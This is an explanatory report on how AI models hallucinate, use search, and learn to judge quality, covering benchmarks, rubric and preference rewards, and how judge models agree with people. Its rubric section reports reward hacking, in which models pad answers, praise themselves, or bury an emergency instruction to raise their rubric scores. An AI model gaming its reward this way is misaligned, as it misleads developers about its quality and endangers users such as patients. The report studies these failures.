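The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly. It is the share of those questions where the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or giving a partly correct one. Because the calculation leaves out every question the model got right, the rate is not the share of all its answers that are false.

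The questions are also meant to be so hard that only an expert in the field would know the answers. An automated system wrote them from authoritative sources, and the researchers tested them on leading models to make sure the final set was difficult enough. The results therefore aren't error rates for everyday questions, such as the date of the earthquake, which models seldom get wrong.

In November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, so a model that abstained from every question would have come fourth. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 was more accurate (39% compared with 36%), but its hallucination rate was 81%. It answered about 49% of all the questions wrongly, despite the instruction to abstain when unsure.

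Model size helps a lot with recall, but it helped less with abstention. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis' launch statement, reported that larger models were generally more accurate, but that Llama 3.1 405B beat larger versions of Kimi K2 on net score because it hallucinated less. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health.

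Models then improved quickly. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a top net score of 44, for GPT-6 Astra, and a top accuracy of 67%, for Claude Fable 5.1. The following month, the company released version 1.1 of the benchmark, which has 3,000 questions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version because the questions are harder, so scores on the two versions aren't comparable.

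Version 1.1 also changes the incentive a little, because Artificial Analysis includes it in an overall ranking of models. Accuracy counts for 10% of that ranking and avoiding hallucinations for 5%. If a model has 60 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 30 abstentions out of 100, replacing one abstention with a right answer adds about 0.07 points to its overall score, and replacing it with a wrong one subtracts about 0.13. Guessing therefore raises the model's expected score only if the guess has more than roughly a 65% chance of being right. But the same ranking gives another 10% to HLE-Diamond, a set of expert-level questions with no penalty for wrong answers.

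### Why the most knowledgeable model may not be the safest

As of 1 November 2026, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy (68%), Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score (54), and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate (4%).

According to the published figures, Fable 5.1 answered 68 of every 100 questions correctly. Its net score, which is correct answers minus wrong ones, was 46, so it answered 22 wrongly and abstained or was partly right on the other 10. Its hallucination rate was therefore 22 out of the 32 questions it did not answer correctly, or about 69%.

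Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%. If its accuracy is x, then x − 0.11(1 − x) = 0.54, which gives an accuracy of about 59% and about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. Argon was outside the top three on net score, so it scored no more than 46. With a hallucination rate of 4%, its accuracy was at most about 48%.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
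|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most about 48% | 2–4% | at least about 50% | 4% | at most 46 |

Dividing the number of right answers by the total number of right and wrong answers shows how likely a definite answer is to be right. The result is 76% (68 out of 90) for Fable 5.1 and about 93% for Carbon. Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but a reader who accepts whatever it states on these questions will be wrong about one time in four, compared with one time in fourteen for Carbon. Carbon achieves this by not fully answering more than a third of the questions.

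Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point to the user and a wrong one loses k points. Over 100 questions, Fable 5.1 scores 68 − 22k points and Carbon scores about 59 − 5k, so they are equal when k is about 0.5. A writer who will look up the deputy's name in the directory anyway loses little from a wrong answer and may prefer Fable 5.1, which answers more often. If she plans to print the name without checking, a wrong answer probably loses her more than half of what a right one is worth, and she should prefer Carbon.

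A low hallucination rate isn't enough to make answers safe either. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, 26%, but it answered only 16% of questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 26% of the rest, or about 22% of all questions, so its definite answers were wrong more often than right. A model that abstained from every question would have a rate of zero. In September 2026, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on the original questions, 1%.

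All these figures come from models that were told to abstain when unsure. Without that instruction, they might well guess more. The figures also measure only recall, whereas many products now let the model search the web before it answers.

### What a web search changes

A search covers recent events and some long-tail facts, and it also lets the model link to its sources. If the model links to the 1906 directory, the writer can open it and read the entry herself, which she can't do when the model recalls a name from memory.

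Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations, but point out that it doesn't remove the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing decisive, a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers still rewards a guess. Search also doesn't help with errors that aren't caused by missing facts, such as miscounting letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one.

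A model also needs some knowledge to search well. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about "MCP", which in AI software stands for Model Context Protocol. A model that doesn't recognise the abbreviation may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find pages on the wrong subject.

Google's FACTS tests measure these abilities separately. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) combines four of them:

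- FACTS Parametric asks factual questions that the model must answer from memory.
- FACTS Search gives the model a search tool. Every model gets the same one, so a better search engine can't explain a better score.
- FACTS Grounding supplies a long document and checks whether the document supports everything in the model's answer.
- FACTS Multimodal asks questions about an image that also require knowledge of the world.

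The separation is useful because the same wrong answer can have different causes. A model might name the wrong deputy because it guessed from memory, because its search missed the directory, or because it found the directory and misread it, perhaps mistaking the recorder's name for his deputy's. It would have a link to the right source only in the last case, and a reader who saw the link but didn't open it would have no reason to doubt the answer.

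Errors can also build up when one search depends on another. Google DeepMind's *Evals* describes DeepSearchQA, a set of 900 research questions in which the model needs the result of each step to take the next. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will answer a six-step question correctly only about 74% of the time (0.95⁶).

The safest response to inadequate sources is again to abstain. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models decline to answer when the text supplied to them is flawed, and found that even leading models struggled. This is a different skill from admitting a gap in memory, because the model has to recognise that relevant text, which often contains a plausible answer, doesn't settle the question.

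### Answers about the news

People most need a search for questions about news, because the events are usually too recent to be in the training text. News is also a hard test of how well models choose and report sources.

The largest audit, now a year old, is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. Journalists from the broadcasters assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. According to the EBU's press release (2025), 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. Attribution to sources was missing, misleading or incorrect in 31% of answers, and 20% had major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information.

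At least 25% of the answers therefore had a significant problem but no major inaccuracy. Many of these may have been roughly true but cited a source that didn't support them, or no source at all. Readers can't check such answers by following the links, which removes much of the advantage of a search. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than double the share of any other assistant, largely because of poor sourcing. The EBU found some improvement on a BBC study from earlier in 2025, and the models behind all four products have changed since.

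A more recent test gave better results on a narrower question. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports on queries that the US broadcaster NPR wrote with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. A likely reason is that a search engine lists pages and leaves the user to weigh them, while a chatbot can compare a claim with its rebuttals. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots, so reliability depends on the product, even when both products use a language model to write their answers.

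The NPR test used stories that fact-checkers had already identified as false. A chatbot has less to draw on when nobody has yet published a rebuttal, or when the problem is a source's bias rather than a false claim. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, found chatbots presenting content from Russian state outlets under EU sanctions. This doesn't contradict the NPR test, since a model can reject the best-known false stories and still rely on the same outlets for other news.

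NewsGuard found a similar weakness in answers about US elections. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes the audit, published in September 2026, which covered 168 answers from seven chatbots. In 81 of them (48.2%), the chatbot cited at least one site that looks like a local newspaper but has ties to a political group. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells reliability ratings for news sources. The audit also counted citations, and an answer that cites a partisan site may still be accurate. But a voter who checked the link would find what looked like an ordinary local paper supporting the answer, and would have to research the paper to learn who was behind it.

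## How a model learns to judge quality

When a writer asks a model whether her story is good, the model has to make a judgement, because it has no published verdict to recall or look up. Post-training does much to shape how it judges. In reinforcement learning, developers have the model write many answers, give each one a score called a reward, and adjust the weights so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. What the model learns about quality therefore depends on what the reward measures.

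### Three sources of reward

A program can supply the reward when it can check the result of a task. It can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run tests on code. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) notes that this works well where there is a ground truth to check against. The check is consistent and unaffected by confident prose. But the program rewards only what it tests, and no program can reliably test whether a story is gripping. Code can pass every test and still be too tangled to maintain, and a model may learn to satisfy the literal wording of a rule without doing the task.

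For open-ended tasks, developers often use a rubric. They list criteria for each request, a judge model decides which ones the answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share:

reward = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here cᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion. A rubric for stories might give 3 points for a consistent plot, 2 for distinct characters and 1 for an ending that resolves the conflict. A story that meets only the first two criteria earns 5/6. Rubrics extend training to tasks such as medical advice, where no program can grade the whole answer. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which rubrics brought relative gains over rating-scale rewards of up to 31% on a test of health advice and 7% on a test of difficult science questions. But a model can learn from a rubric only what the rubric's writer included and the judge model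 can recognise. Developers can also combine the two methods, as in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), which uses programs for the criteria they can check and a model for the rest.

The reward can also come from human preferences. People compare two answers and pick the better one, and developers train a separate reward model to predict their choices. In the usual version, the reward model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is:

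P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The logistic function σ is the same as in the formula for recall. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. People don't have to explain their choices, so the choices can reflect standards that nobody has written down. They also reflect people's biases, including a preference for long and agreeable answers. Collecting choices for long, complicated tasks is expensive.

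### Dividing a preference into parts

A group may apply a standard consistently without being able to put it fully into words. This is a tacit standard. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of people's judgement such standards might account for. They divide a preference for a text X into four parts:

P(X) = V(X) + A(X) + T(X) + ε(X)

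Take an academic paper, and suppose the preference is that other researchers cite it often.

- V is the part that a program can check, such as whether the experiments are reproducible.
- A is the part that people can put into words but a program can't check, such as whether the paper compares its method with appropriate alternatives.
- T is what remains of the shared preference. Elegant presentation might belong here, if researchers recognise it but can't define it well enough for a judge model to score.
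- ε is noise and personal preference. One researcher cites the paper because a friend wrote it, and another never comes across it.

To estimate these parts, Spangher and colleagues collected decisions that people had already made for their own purposes. Their dataset, CreativePreferences, contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements, organised into 42 prediction tasks in seven fields. Some tasks are about gatekeepers, such as reviewers who accept papers, and others are about judges who award prizes or crowds who vote for jokes. Most of the judgements are vote and engagement totals, but about 16 million are individually recorded decisions, reviews and votes.

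For each task they compared three predictors. The program predictor uses only automatic checks. The rubric predictor also uses scores from a judge model, usually Gemma-4-31B, which rates each text against written criteria. The full predictor is Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, which they trained on the texts and people's decisions about them. They tried it with and without the other predictors' scores and kept the better result. They also fitted the program and rubric predictors to the same decisions, so a poor choice of weights is unlikely to explain why a rubric does badly.

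They scored each predictor by its AUC, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen text that people did not prefer. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The share of the preference that people can put into words is then:

share in words = (AUC of rubric predictor − 0.5) / (AUC of full predictor − 0.5)

For citations, the program predictor scored 0.695, the rubric predictor 0.724 and the full predictor 0.888, which is 0.388 above the chance level of 0.5. Program checks account for 50% of that 0.388, and written criteria add about 8%. The rubric didn't cover the remaining 42%. These percentages exclude noise and personal preference, which partly explain why even the full predictor scored below 1.

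One paper in the data, "Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks", became very widely cited. The full predictor gave it a 96% chance of being highly cited, and the rubric predictor gave it 30%. Llama may have learned in pretraining that the paper was famous, which makes the example less impressive. Spangher and colleagues checked for this on five tasks and found that the full predictor's advantage was no larger on texts Llama could have seen than on texts it could not have seen.

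### How much people can put into words

Spangher and colleagues report that people can put into words at least 85% of shared preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. These figures are typical for each field, but some tasks fall well below them. The table shows the results of applying the formula to their published scores for the 28 tasks that have a usable full predictor.

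| Field | Tasks | Median share in words | Range across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 5 | 92% | 72–100% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 91% | 74–95% |
| Journalism | 4 | 88% | 68–95% |
| Law and policy | 2 | 86% | 85–88% |
| Humour | 5 | 85% | 68–96% |
| Fiction | 5 | 66% | 27–100% |
| Academic papers | 3 | 61% | 58–64% |

The paper's introduction groups humour with the fields that are hard to put into words, but then calls it highly articulable. The results by task support the second description. The share is 85% for votes on jokes, 88% for the staff picks of a comedy show's hashtag game and 81% for a newspaper's humour contest. The other two tasks are to predict which posts moderators removed from humour forums, which has more to do with rules than with being funny. Humour stands out because programs can check so little of it, with a median of only 30%. A judge model can follow the instruction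 "look for misdirection and a reveal", but it is hard to write a program that does.

The very low figure for fiction, 27%, also comes from moderators' removals. It combines data from four forums with different rules, which makes a single rubric look worse than it would within one forum.

A low share could simply mean that the researchers missed some good criteria. They used four automatic methods to search for criteria, then estimated what they had missed with Alan Turing's idea about items that appear only once, the same idea that Kalai and colleagues applied to birthdays. If the search has raised the score by G, and a fraction μ of the last round's proposals were new, the criteria still undiscovered should add at most about:

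G × μ / (1 − μ)

For votes on jokes, the search raised the rubric predictor's score from 0.689 to 0.721, and 40% of the final proposals were new. The limit on further gains from adding criteria is therefore 0.032 × 0.4/0.6, or about 0.02. The full predictor scored 0.760, so more criteria could close about half the remaining gap. For the BBC's most-read stories, the limit is larger than the gap, so better criteria might close the gap completely. For votes on short stories, the rubric predictor levelled off at about 0.67, far below the full predictor's 0.792.

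This estimate assumes that the search finds the most valuable criteria first. It also covers only criteria that the automatic methods might propose or that the researchers collected from existing guidance. No expert wrote a rubric for the study, and an experienced fiction editor might do better. A stronger judge model seems less likely to help much, since on two tasks, combining the scores of seven judge models raised the result by no more than 0.005.

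The full predictor might also be using clues unrelated to quality, such as an answer's position on the page or the standard formatting of a press release. Spangher and colleagues removed everything in its scores that a list of such clues could predict. After this correction, it still outperformed the rubric predictor on only three of 13 tasks: votes on stories, citations, and whether an agency agreed with public comments on a proposed rule. They call the other ten results uninformative because the correction also removes real quality. If longer stories tend to be better, for example, correcting for length penalises good stories. This objection is reasonable, but the evidence for an unwritten standard is still much stronger for stories and citations than for the other fields. The public comments result is less convincing because it depended heavily on how the researchers split the data.

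The percentages also leave out whatever the full predictor couldn't learn. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, it predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.777 from abstracts and basic information about the papers. The average recommendation of half the reviewers predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.881, though those reviewers had an advantage because they had read the whole paper and influenced the decision. Still, the 61% is a share of what a small model could predict, which may be well short of everything the reviewers had in common.

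### What a rubric leaves out

Some qualities of a text are hard to score because they depend on other texts. Regular readers of a joke forum, for example, recognise the puns they have seen many times. When Spangher and colleagues used a judge model to check whether jokes used a device that regulars would find low-effort or overused, it flagged 99% of them. The model was given one joke at a time, with no others for comparison. The full predictor had trained on thousands of jokes from the same forum, so it could learn what was common there.

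The two predictors also seem to rank different kinds of fiction highly. For a prompt about a necromancer, the rubric predictor's top-ranked story was a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue, with top marks on every criterion for rising tension and payoff, and none for voice. The full predictor's top-ranked story was a first-person account with no dialogue and the opposite marks. Each predictor ranked the other's top story around tenth out of 22.

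Spangher and colleagues argue from experiments like this that selecting for written criteria loses some of what people value without stating it, while the reverse is less true. They had several models write stories, jokes and mathematics answers, mixed in some human ones and compared the predictors' rankings. On average, the full predictor's top-ranked text was at the 71st percentile of the rubric predictor's ranking, and the rubric predictor's top-ranked text was at the 69th percentile of the full predictor's. Their main text gives these figures as 0.7 and 0.6, which makes the difference look larger. For mathematics answers, the difference was reversed but too small to be conclusive. Nobody rated the machine-written texts or trained a model on either predictor's choices, so this experiment only weakly supports the argument.

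Researchers who did train models on rubrics provide better support. They describe reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without getting better at the task. The weighted sum makes this easy. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for telling the person to call an ambulance immediately and 1 point for each of six useful extras. An answer that includes all the extras but forgets the ambulance earns 6 of the 11 points, while one that says only "call an ambulance" earns 5.

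*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this pattern in medical consultations. As training continued, the model's answers met more of the rubric's criteria but became less appropriate than the untrained model's when judged on separate criteria from physicians. In one answer to an emergency, the instruction to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. The paper attributes the problem to the way the criteria were added up, and its remedy is to group the same criteria into a few broader dimensions.

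Applying the rubric more accurately doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong judge models preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric, but similar judge models preferred the original model's answers when they compared the two without it. The rubric rewarded covering every point more than it penalized padding, irrelevance and factual errors. These judges were also models, so the result doesn't directly show what people would prefer, but the medical study provides similar evidence using criteria from physicians.

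Rubrics can even make a model less likely to say that it doesn't know. *ImpossibleRubrics* tests questions that can't be answered from the supplied evidence, and includes a rubric that gives more credit to an unsupported conclusion than to a statement that the evidence is insufficient. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that self-praise also earns undeserved points from a judge model. *Rubric Dropout* proposes hiding randomly chosen criteria in each round of training, so that a model can't rely on one template that satisfies them all.

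### What people's choices can teach

The full predictor bears on whether language models give weak verdicts because they can't learn people's standards or because developers train them on the wrong signal. It is a small model, about a quarter of the size of the judge model that scored the rubrics. It learned from stories and whether readers had voted for them, without being given criteria for a good story, and it predicted votes on new stories better than the rubrics did.

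Spangher and colleagues also tested the two predictors on choosing between competing texts. On 523 writing prompts for which some stories had done well with readers and others had not, the full predictor's top choice was one of the successful stories 72.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the rubric predictor and 54.2% for a random pick. On 992 mathematics questions, it picked the answer that the person asking had accepted 56.8% of the time, compared with 50.1% for the rubric predictor and 42.4% for a random pick. But the two predictors did equally well at choosing which code changes a project's maintainers had accepted.

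The stories therefore contain information about readers' preferences that the rubrics did not capture but a small model can learn. More examples would probably help, since the score on stories was still rising by about 0.03 with each doubling of the training set when it reached its full size of almost 77,000. This suggests that part of the weakness in models' judgements comes from the training signal, which developers could improve by including more of people's actual choices.

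The full predictor still has limitations as a reward for training models. It learned what one forum votes for, and votes depend on when someone posts a story as well as on how good it is. It also gives no reasons, so a writer could learn from it that readers would probably dislike her draft, but not what to change. And it may be prone to overrating machine-written text. In pools where people wrote a quarter of the stories, the rubric predictor ranked a human story first 74% of the time, compared with 55% for the full predictor. A model trained against the full predictor might learn to write stories that score well but that no reader would enjoy.

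### Whether taste needs experience or membership of a group

Some sceptics think that better training data won't be enough. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that experts acquire much of their judgement by talking to one another within closed groups, and that models don't have access to these conversations. Harry Collins is a sociologist who has spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists. In an earlier study, he sent several of them a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One called it professionally done, but they all decided to ignore it. They had never heard of the journal or the author, the style seemed wrong, and they recognised a familiar kind of attack on relativity. They had learned to weigh these signs as apprentices in the field rather than from written rules.

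Collins and Thorne's other example is an early type of carbon dioxide laser. Scientists who built one from the circuit diagram naturally put its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser didn't work. Those in contact with a successful laboratory copied its practice of hanging the capacitor upside down just above the top electrode. The laser needed the short connecting wire that this allowed, but not everyone who copied the arrangement knew why it worked. The explanation was published later. On this view, a model that learns from text will always be weakest at the start of a new line of research, when researchers are still sharing the important knowledge in conversation.

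Some of the evidence fits this account. Academic papers have the lowest median share in words of the seven fields, and Spangher and colleagues suggest that small scholarly communities set standards that newcomers learn by taking part. Across tasks, the part that rubrics missed tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision (a correlation of 0.46). Collins's theory, in which such knowledge belongs to a group, predicts something similar. But choices by expert panels were easier to put into words than votes by large crowds, which counts against the idea that closed groups of experts have the most tacit standards.

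Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, found a related limit in a game between two models. One model labelled texts according to a concept, and the other tried to work out the first model's instruction from the labelled texts. They tested about 1,200 concepts. Models could pass on simple patterns, such as a joke ending with a surprise, and results for larger models suggested that future ones would manage concepts about the structure of a whole story. Concepts tied to identity and social groups, such as "comic voice", seemed likely to stay difficult, and giving examples helped little. People agreed moderately or well on 76% of the concepts that models struggled with, so most of those concepts do have a shared meaning.

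The best reply to Collins and Thorne is that private conversations lead to public decisions. A model can't hear researchers discuss a paper, but it can learn from thousands of papers and what became of them. The full predictor ranked papers by future citations from little more than their abstracts, and still scored 0.773 after the strict correction for irrelevant clues. Collins and Thorne anticipate part of this reply, accepting that a model might stumble on similar criteria from written sources but objecting that statistics of past acceptance would rule out radical new ideas. The reply also fails for the laser, because a new technique in a handful of laboratories leaves no large record of decisions to train on. They also concede that a model might one day join an expert community and learn from its talk, as Collins did. Like him, it would still lack the broad training in physics that comes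 before the specialism.

Experimental History's *Infinite midwit*, an essay by the psychologist Adam Mastroianni, separates problems with verifiable solutions from vague ones, such as how to live a good life, and argues that training can improve only the skill needed for the first kind. Mastroianni compares good writing to a recipe that readers cook with their own experience. Someone who has been rejected can tell whether a description of rejection is right, while a model has only the text and no experience to check it against. Mastroianni says he acquired his own taste in research by bringing ideas to his advisor for five years. Bad ideas bored the advisor at once and better ones took longer, until Mastroianni began to get bored first. He thinks no score, panel or crowd could replace this apprenticeship.

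The story of the advisor supports training on choices more than it undermines it. The student learned from somebody's reactions to hundreds of examples, without a list of criteria, and the full predictor learned from readers' votes in much the same way. So the claim that training can't improve this kind of judgement at all is too strong. But predicting which stories readers will like is different from writing one, and most of the essay's complaints are about the writing. The evidence for those complaints is the impressions of Mastroianni and three other writers. Mastroianni also accepts that he could be proved wrong if somebody found a way to turn vague problems into well-defined ones.

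The essay is more persuasive about questions such as whether the writer should leave her job. Developers could collect the decisions of thousands of people in her position and train a model to predict them. The model would learn what people like her tend to choose, which may not be good for her.

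## How well models judge writing and everyday answers

General chatbots usually have not been trained on readers' votes for stories. How closely their judgements of a story match people's depends heavily on the criterion.

### The same judges on three criteria

The best-controlled comparison between criteria comes from the Indian-language test by Mukherjee and colleagues, in which the same five models and three people scored every answer on three criteria. Differences in how well the models did on each criterion therefore can't be due to different judges or different answers. The table gives the average correlation between two models, between two people, and between a model and a person. The last column is the model-person correlation divided by the correlation between two people.

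| Criterion | Two models | Two people | A model and a person | Share of human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality: does the answer do what the task required? | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |
| Language: is it grammatical and natural to a native speaker? | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations: does it contain unsupported content? | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |

The pattern held for questions about health, money and everyday life. The models reached 85–92% of the human level on task quality and 49–66% on the other two criteria.

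Mukherjee and colleagues call task quality objective and the other two criteria subjective. "Subjective" is a poor name for the criterion about hallucinations, because whether a statement has support is a factual question that someone could look up. But the models had instructions not to browse and to rely on general knowledge and the text. A judge who doesn't know whether a particular savings scheme exists can only guess whether it is made up. People may disagree on such cases because they know different things. A search would settle that kind of disagreement, but not one about whether a story is moving.

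The language criterion also depends on more than taste, because native speakers share a tacit sense of what sounds natural. A model that has seen little Odia or Kannada may not have learned it. A judge can find most of the evidence for task quality in the question and the answer, but needs outside facts or a native speaker's sense of the language for the other two criteria.

This makes it risky to apply the 58% to English. Even among the eight Indian languages, the models agreed with one another more than with people by 0.227 in Bengali but by only 0.005 in Telugu, though some of the samples were small. The study also has just one objective criterion, and its five judges include both GPT-4, from 2023, and newer models such as Grok 4.

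### How judges share a blind spot

On language and hallucinations, the models agreed with one another as much as people did, yet agreed much less with people. A set of invented scores shows how this can happen. Two models and two people rate four answers to a question about back pain, out of five:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough, recommends an affordable treatment | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
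| Thorough, recommends an expensive treatment | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Brief, recommends an affordable treatment | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Brief, recommends an expensive treatment | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The two models' scores correlate at 0.8, as do the two people's. But the average correlation between a model and a person is zero, because the models give higher scores for thoroughness and the people care about cost. Someone who saw only the models' scores would see strong agreement and no sign of a problem. Averaging the models' scores gives 4.5, 4.5, 1.5 and 1.5, which removes their individual quirks but still doesn't account for cost.

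Real judges overlap more than this, but some of the health answers that Mukherjee and colleagues examined show a similar split. The models scored the answers on medical completeness, while people also considered affordability, reassurance and how vulnerable a patient is when dealing with institutions.

To test whether averaging several models solves the problem, the researchers used the average of two people's scores as the target and compared the models with the third person. They report the results as angles, and the cosine of each angle is a correlation. The table converts them and adds an estimate for a panel of five people. If any two people correlate at r, the average of k people should correlate with the average of m others at:

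r√(km) / √([1 + (k − 1)r] × [1 + (m − 1)r])

For the language criterion, r is 0.357, k is 5 and m is 2, which gives 0.62. This assumes that additional people would agree as well as the original three did.

| Criterion | One model | Five models averaged | One person | Five people averaged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Language | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
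| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

Averaging several models helps. On task quality, two models together beat one person. On the other two criteria, five models still do slightly worse than one person, and Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that no number of similar models would match one person. Compared with five people, the five models reach 86%, 61% and 66% of the human level, almost the same shares as for single models. Averaging cancels individual quirks among both people and models, so the gap between them stays about the same.

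Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent judgements. On a separate set of health answers, each of the three pairs with the most similar scores consisted of models from different companies, such as GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. Overlapping training text and similar post-training are the likely causes, but the study doesn't test them. Its results also don't show whether the models miss what people value or detect it but give it too little weight.

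The same health answers gave the worst results. When judges chose the better of two answers, the models agreed with one another (average kappa 0.445) more than they agreed with people (0.128). GPT-5.5, the newest judge in the study, took part only in this test, and its scores correlated with people's at 0.123. These figures are hard to interpret because the data don't record which of the 15 people gave each rating. Nobody can therefore calculate how much the people agreed with one another, and noisy ratings may explain some of the gap between models and people.

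Showing a judge model a few answers that people had already rated helped more than most kinds of training. With up to three such examples per criterion, the correlation for Sarvam-M, an Indian model, rose from 0.106 to 0.184. Training the model on people's ratings and choices, without examples in the prompt, brought the correlation to 0.136 at best.

### Choosing the better of two texts

If models judge best where they can check something, they should struggle to judge writing once the checkable flaws are removed. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a benchmark called WritingPreferenceBench.

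The researchers had 20 models respond to writing prompts in 51 categories, from poems and fantasy stories to product reviews. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses because they had serious grammatical errors, were factually inconsistent or ignored the prompt. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative and fit to publish. The researchers kept a pair of texts only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same one, the scores differed by at least a point, and the texts had no other obvious difference, such as a large gap in length. This left 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones.

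On average, fourteen general models chose the preferred text 53.9% of the time and seven specialised reward models 58.2%, when guessing would give 50%. On RewardBench, an older test that includes factual errors and safety violations, reward models reach 95%. Ying and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly learn to detect errors. That is plausible, though the two tests also differ in other ways.

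The averages hide large differences between models:

| Judge | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Reward model | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | General model | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General model | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| Claude 4 Opus (with reasoning) | General model | 61.0% | 56.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | General model | 48.1% | 42.0% |

The best reward model is small, so the annotators' preferences contain a pattern that even a small model can learn. It writes out its reasoning before it gives a score, and Ying and colleagues credit the reasoning for its success. But two other reward models that also reason first scored between 50% and 63%, and general models with reasoning did no better than those without. The reward models' average is also uncertain, because two of them have the same English results in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying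 error in the paper.

o3's 42.0% on the Chinese pairs is too far below 50% to be bad luck. With 600 pairs, a judge that guessed would almost never score so low. o3 evidently had consistent preferences, and they ran against the annotators'.

Scores also varied widely between genres. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the preferred text for 80% of the English poems but only 35% of the English scripts. Part of this is noise, since the percentages imply only 25 pairs of poems and 23 pairs of scripts. Still, 13 of the 14 general models scored below 50% on the scripts. These aren't 13 independent results, because the models all judged the same 23 pairs, but a weakness the models share would also produce this pattern.

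The texts still differed in at least one checkable way, their length. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although a few very long texts inflate the first figure (the medians are 962 and 792). A judge that always chose the longer text might well have beaten the average general model.

### Grading creativity

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) took 100 random stories from a Reddit writing forum and had five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write another 100. They did not screen out stories with errors or thin detail, so the stories still differed in ways that could be checked. A group of 115 people and one judge model, Llama 3.3 70B, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven dimensions without being told who had written them.

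The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two judges rank every possible pair of stories:

τ = share of pairs ranked in the same order − share ranked in opposite orders

This is the basic version, and the study used one that adjusts for ties. On the human-written stories, tau exceeded 0.30 only for elaboration (0.31), which is the amount of detail and development in a story. It was 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Elaboration is the dimension closest to something a program could count, because it depends partly on length and detail.

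These figures look worse than they are, because tau is lower than Pearson's correlation for the same strength of relationship. A tau of 0.31 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.47 if both sets of scores followed a bell curve, but they don't, so this is only a rough guide. Each story also had only about two human ratings, and the study doesn't report how well the raters agreed. The result for elaboration could therefore be close to the human level, but the result for surprise is too low for that unless people's own ratings of surprise were almost random.

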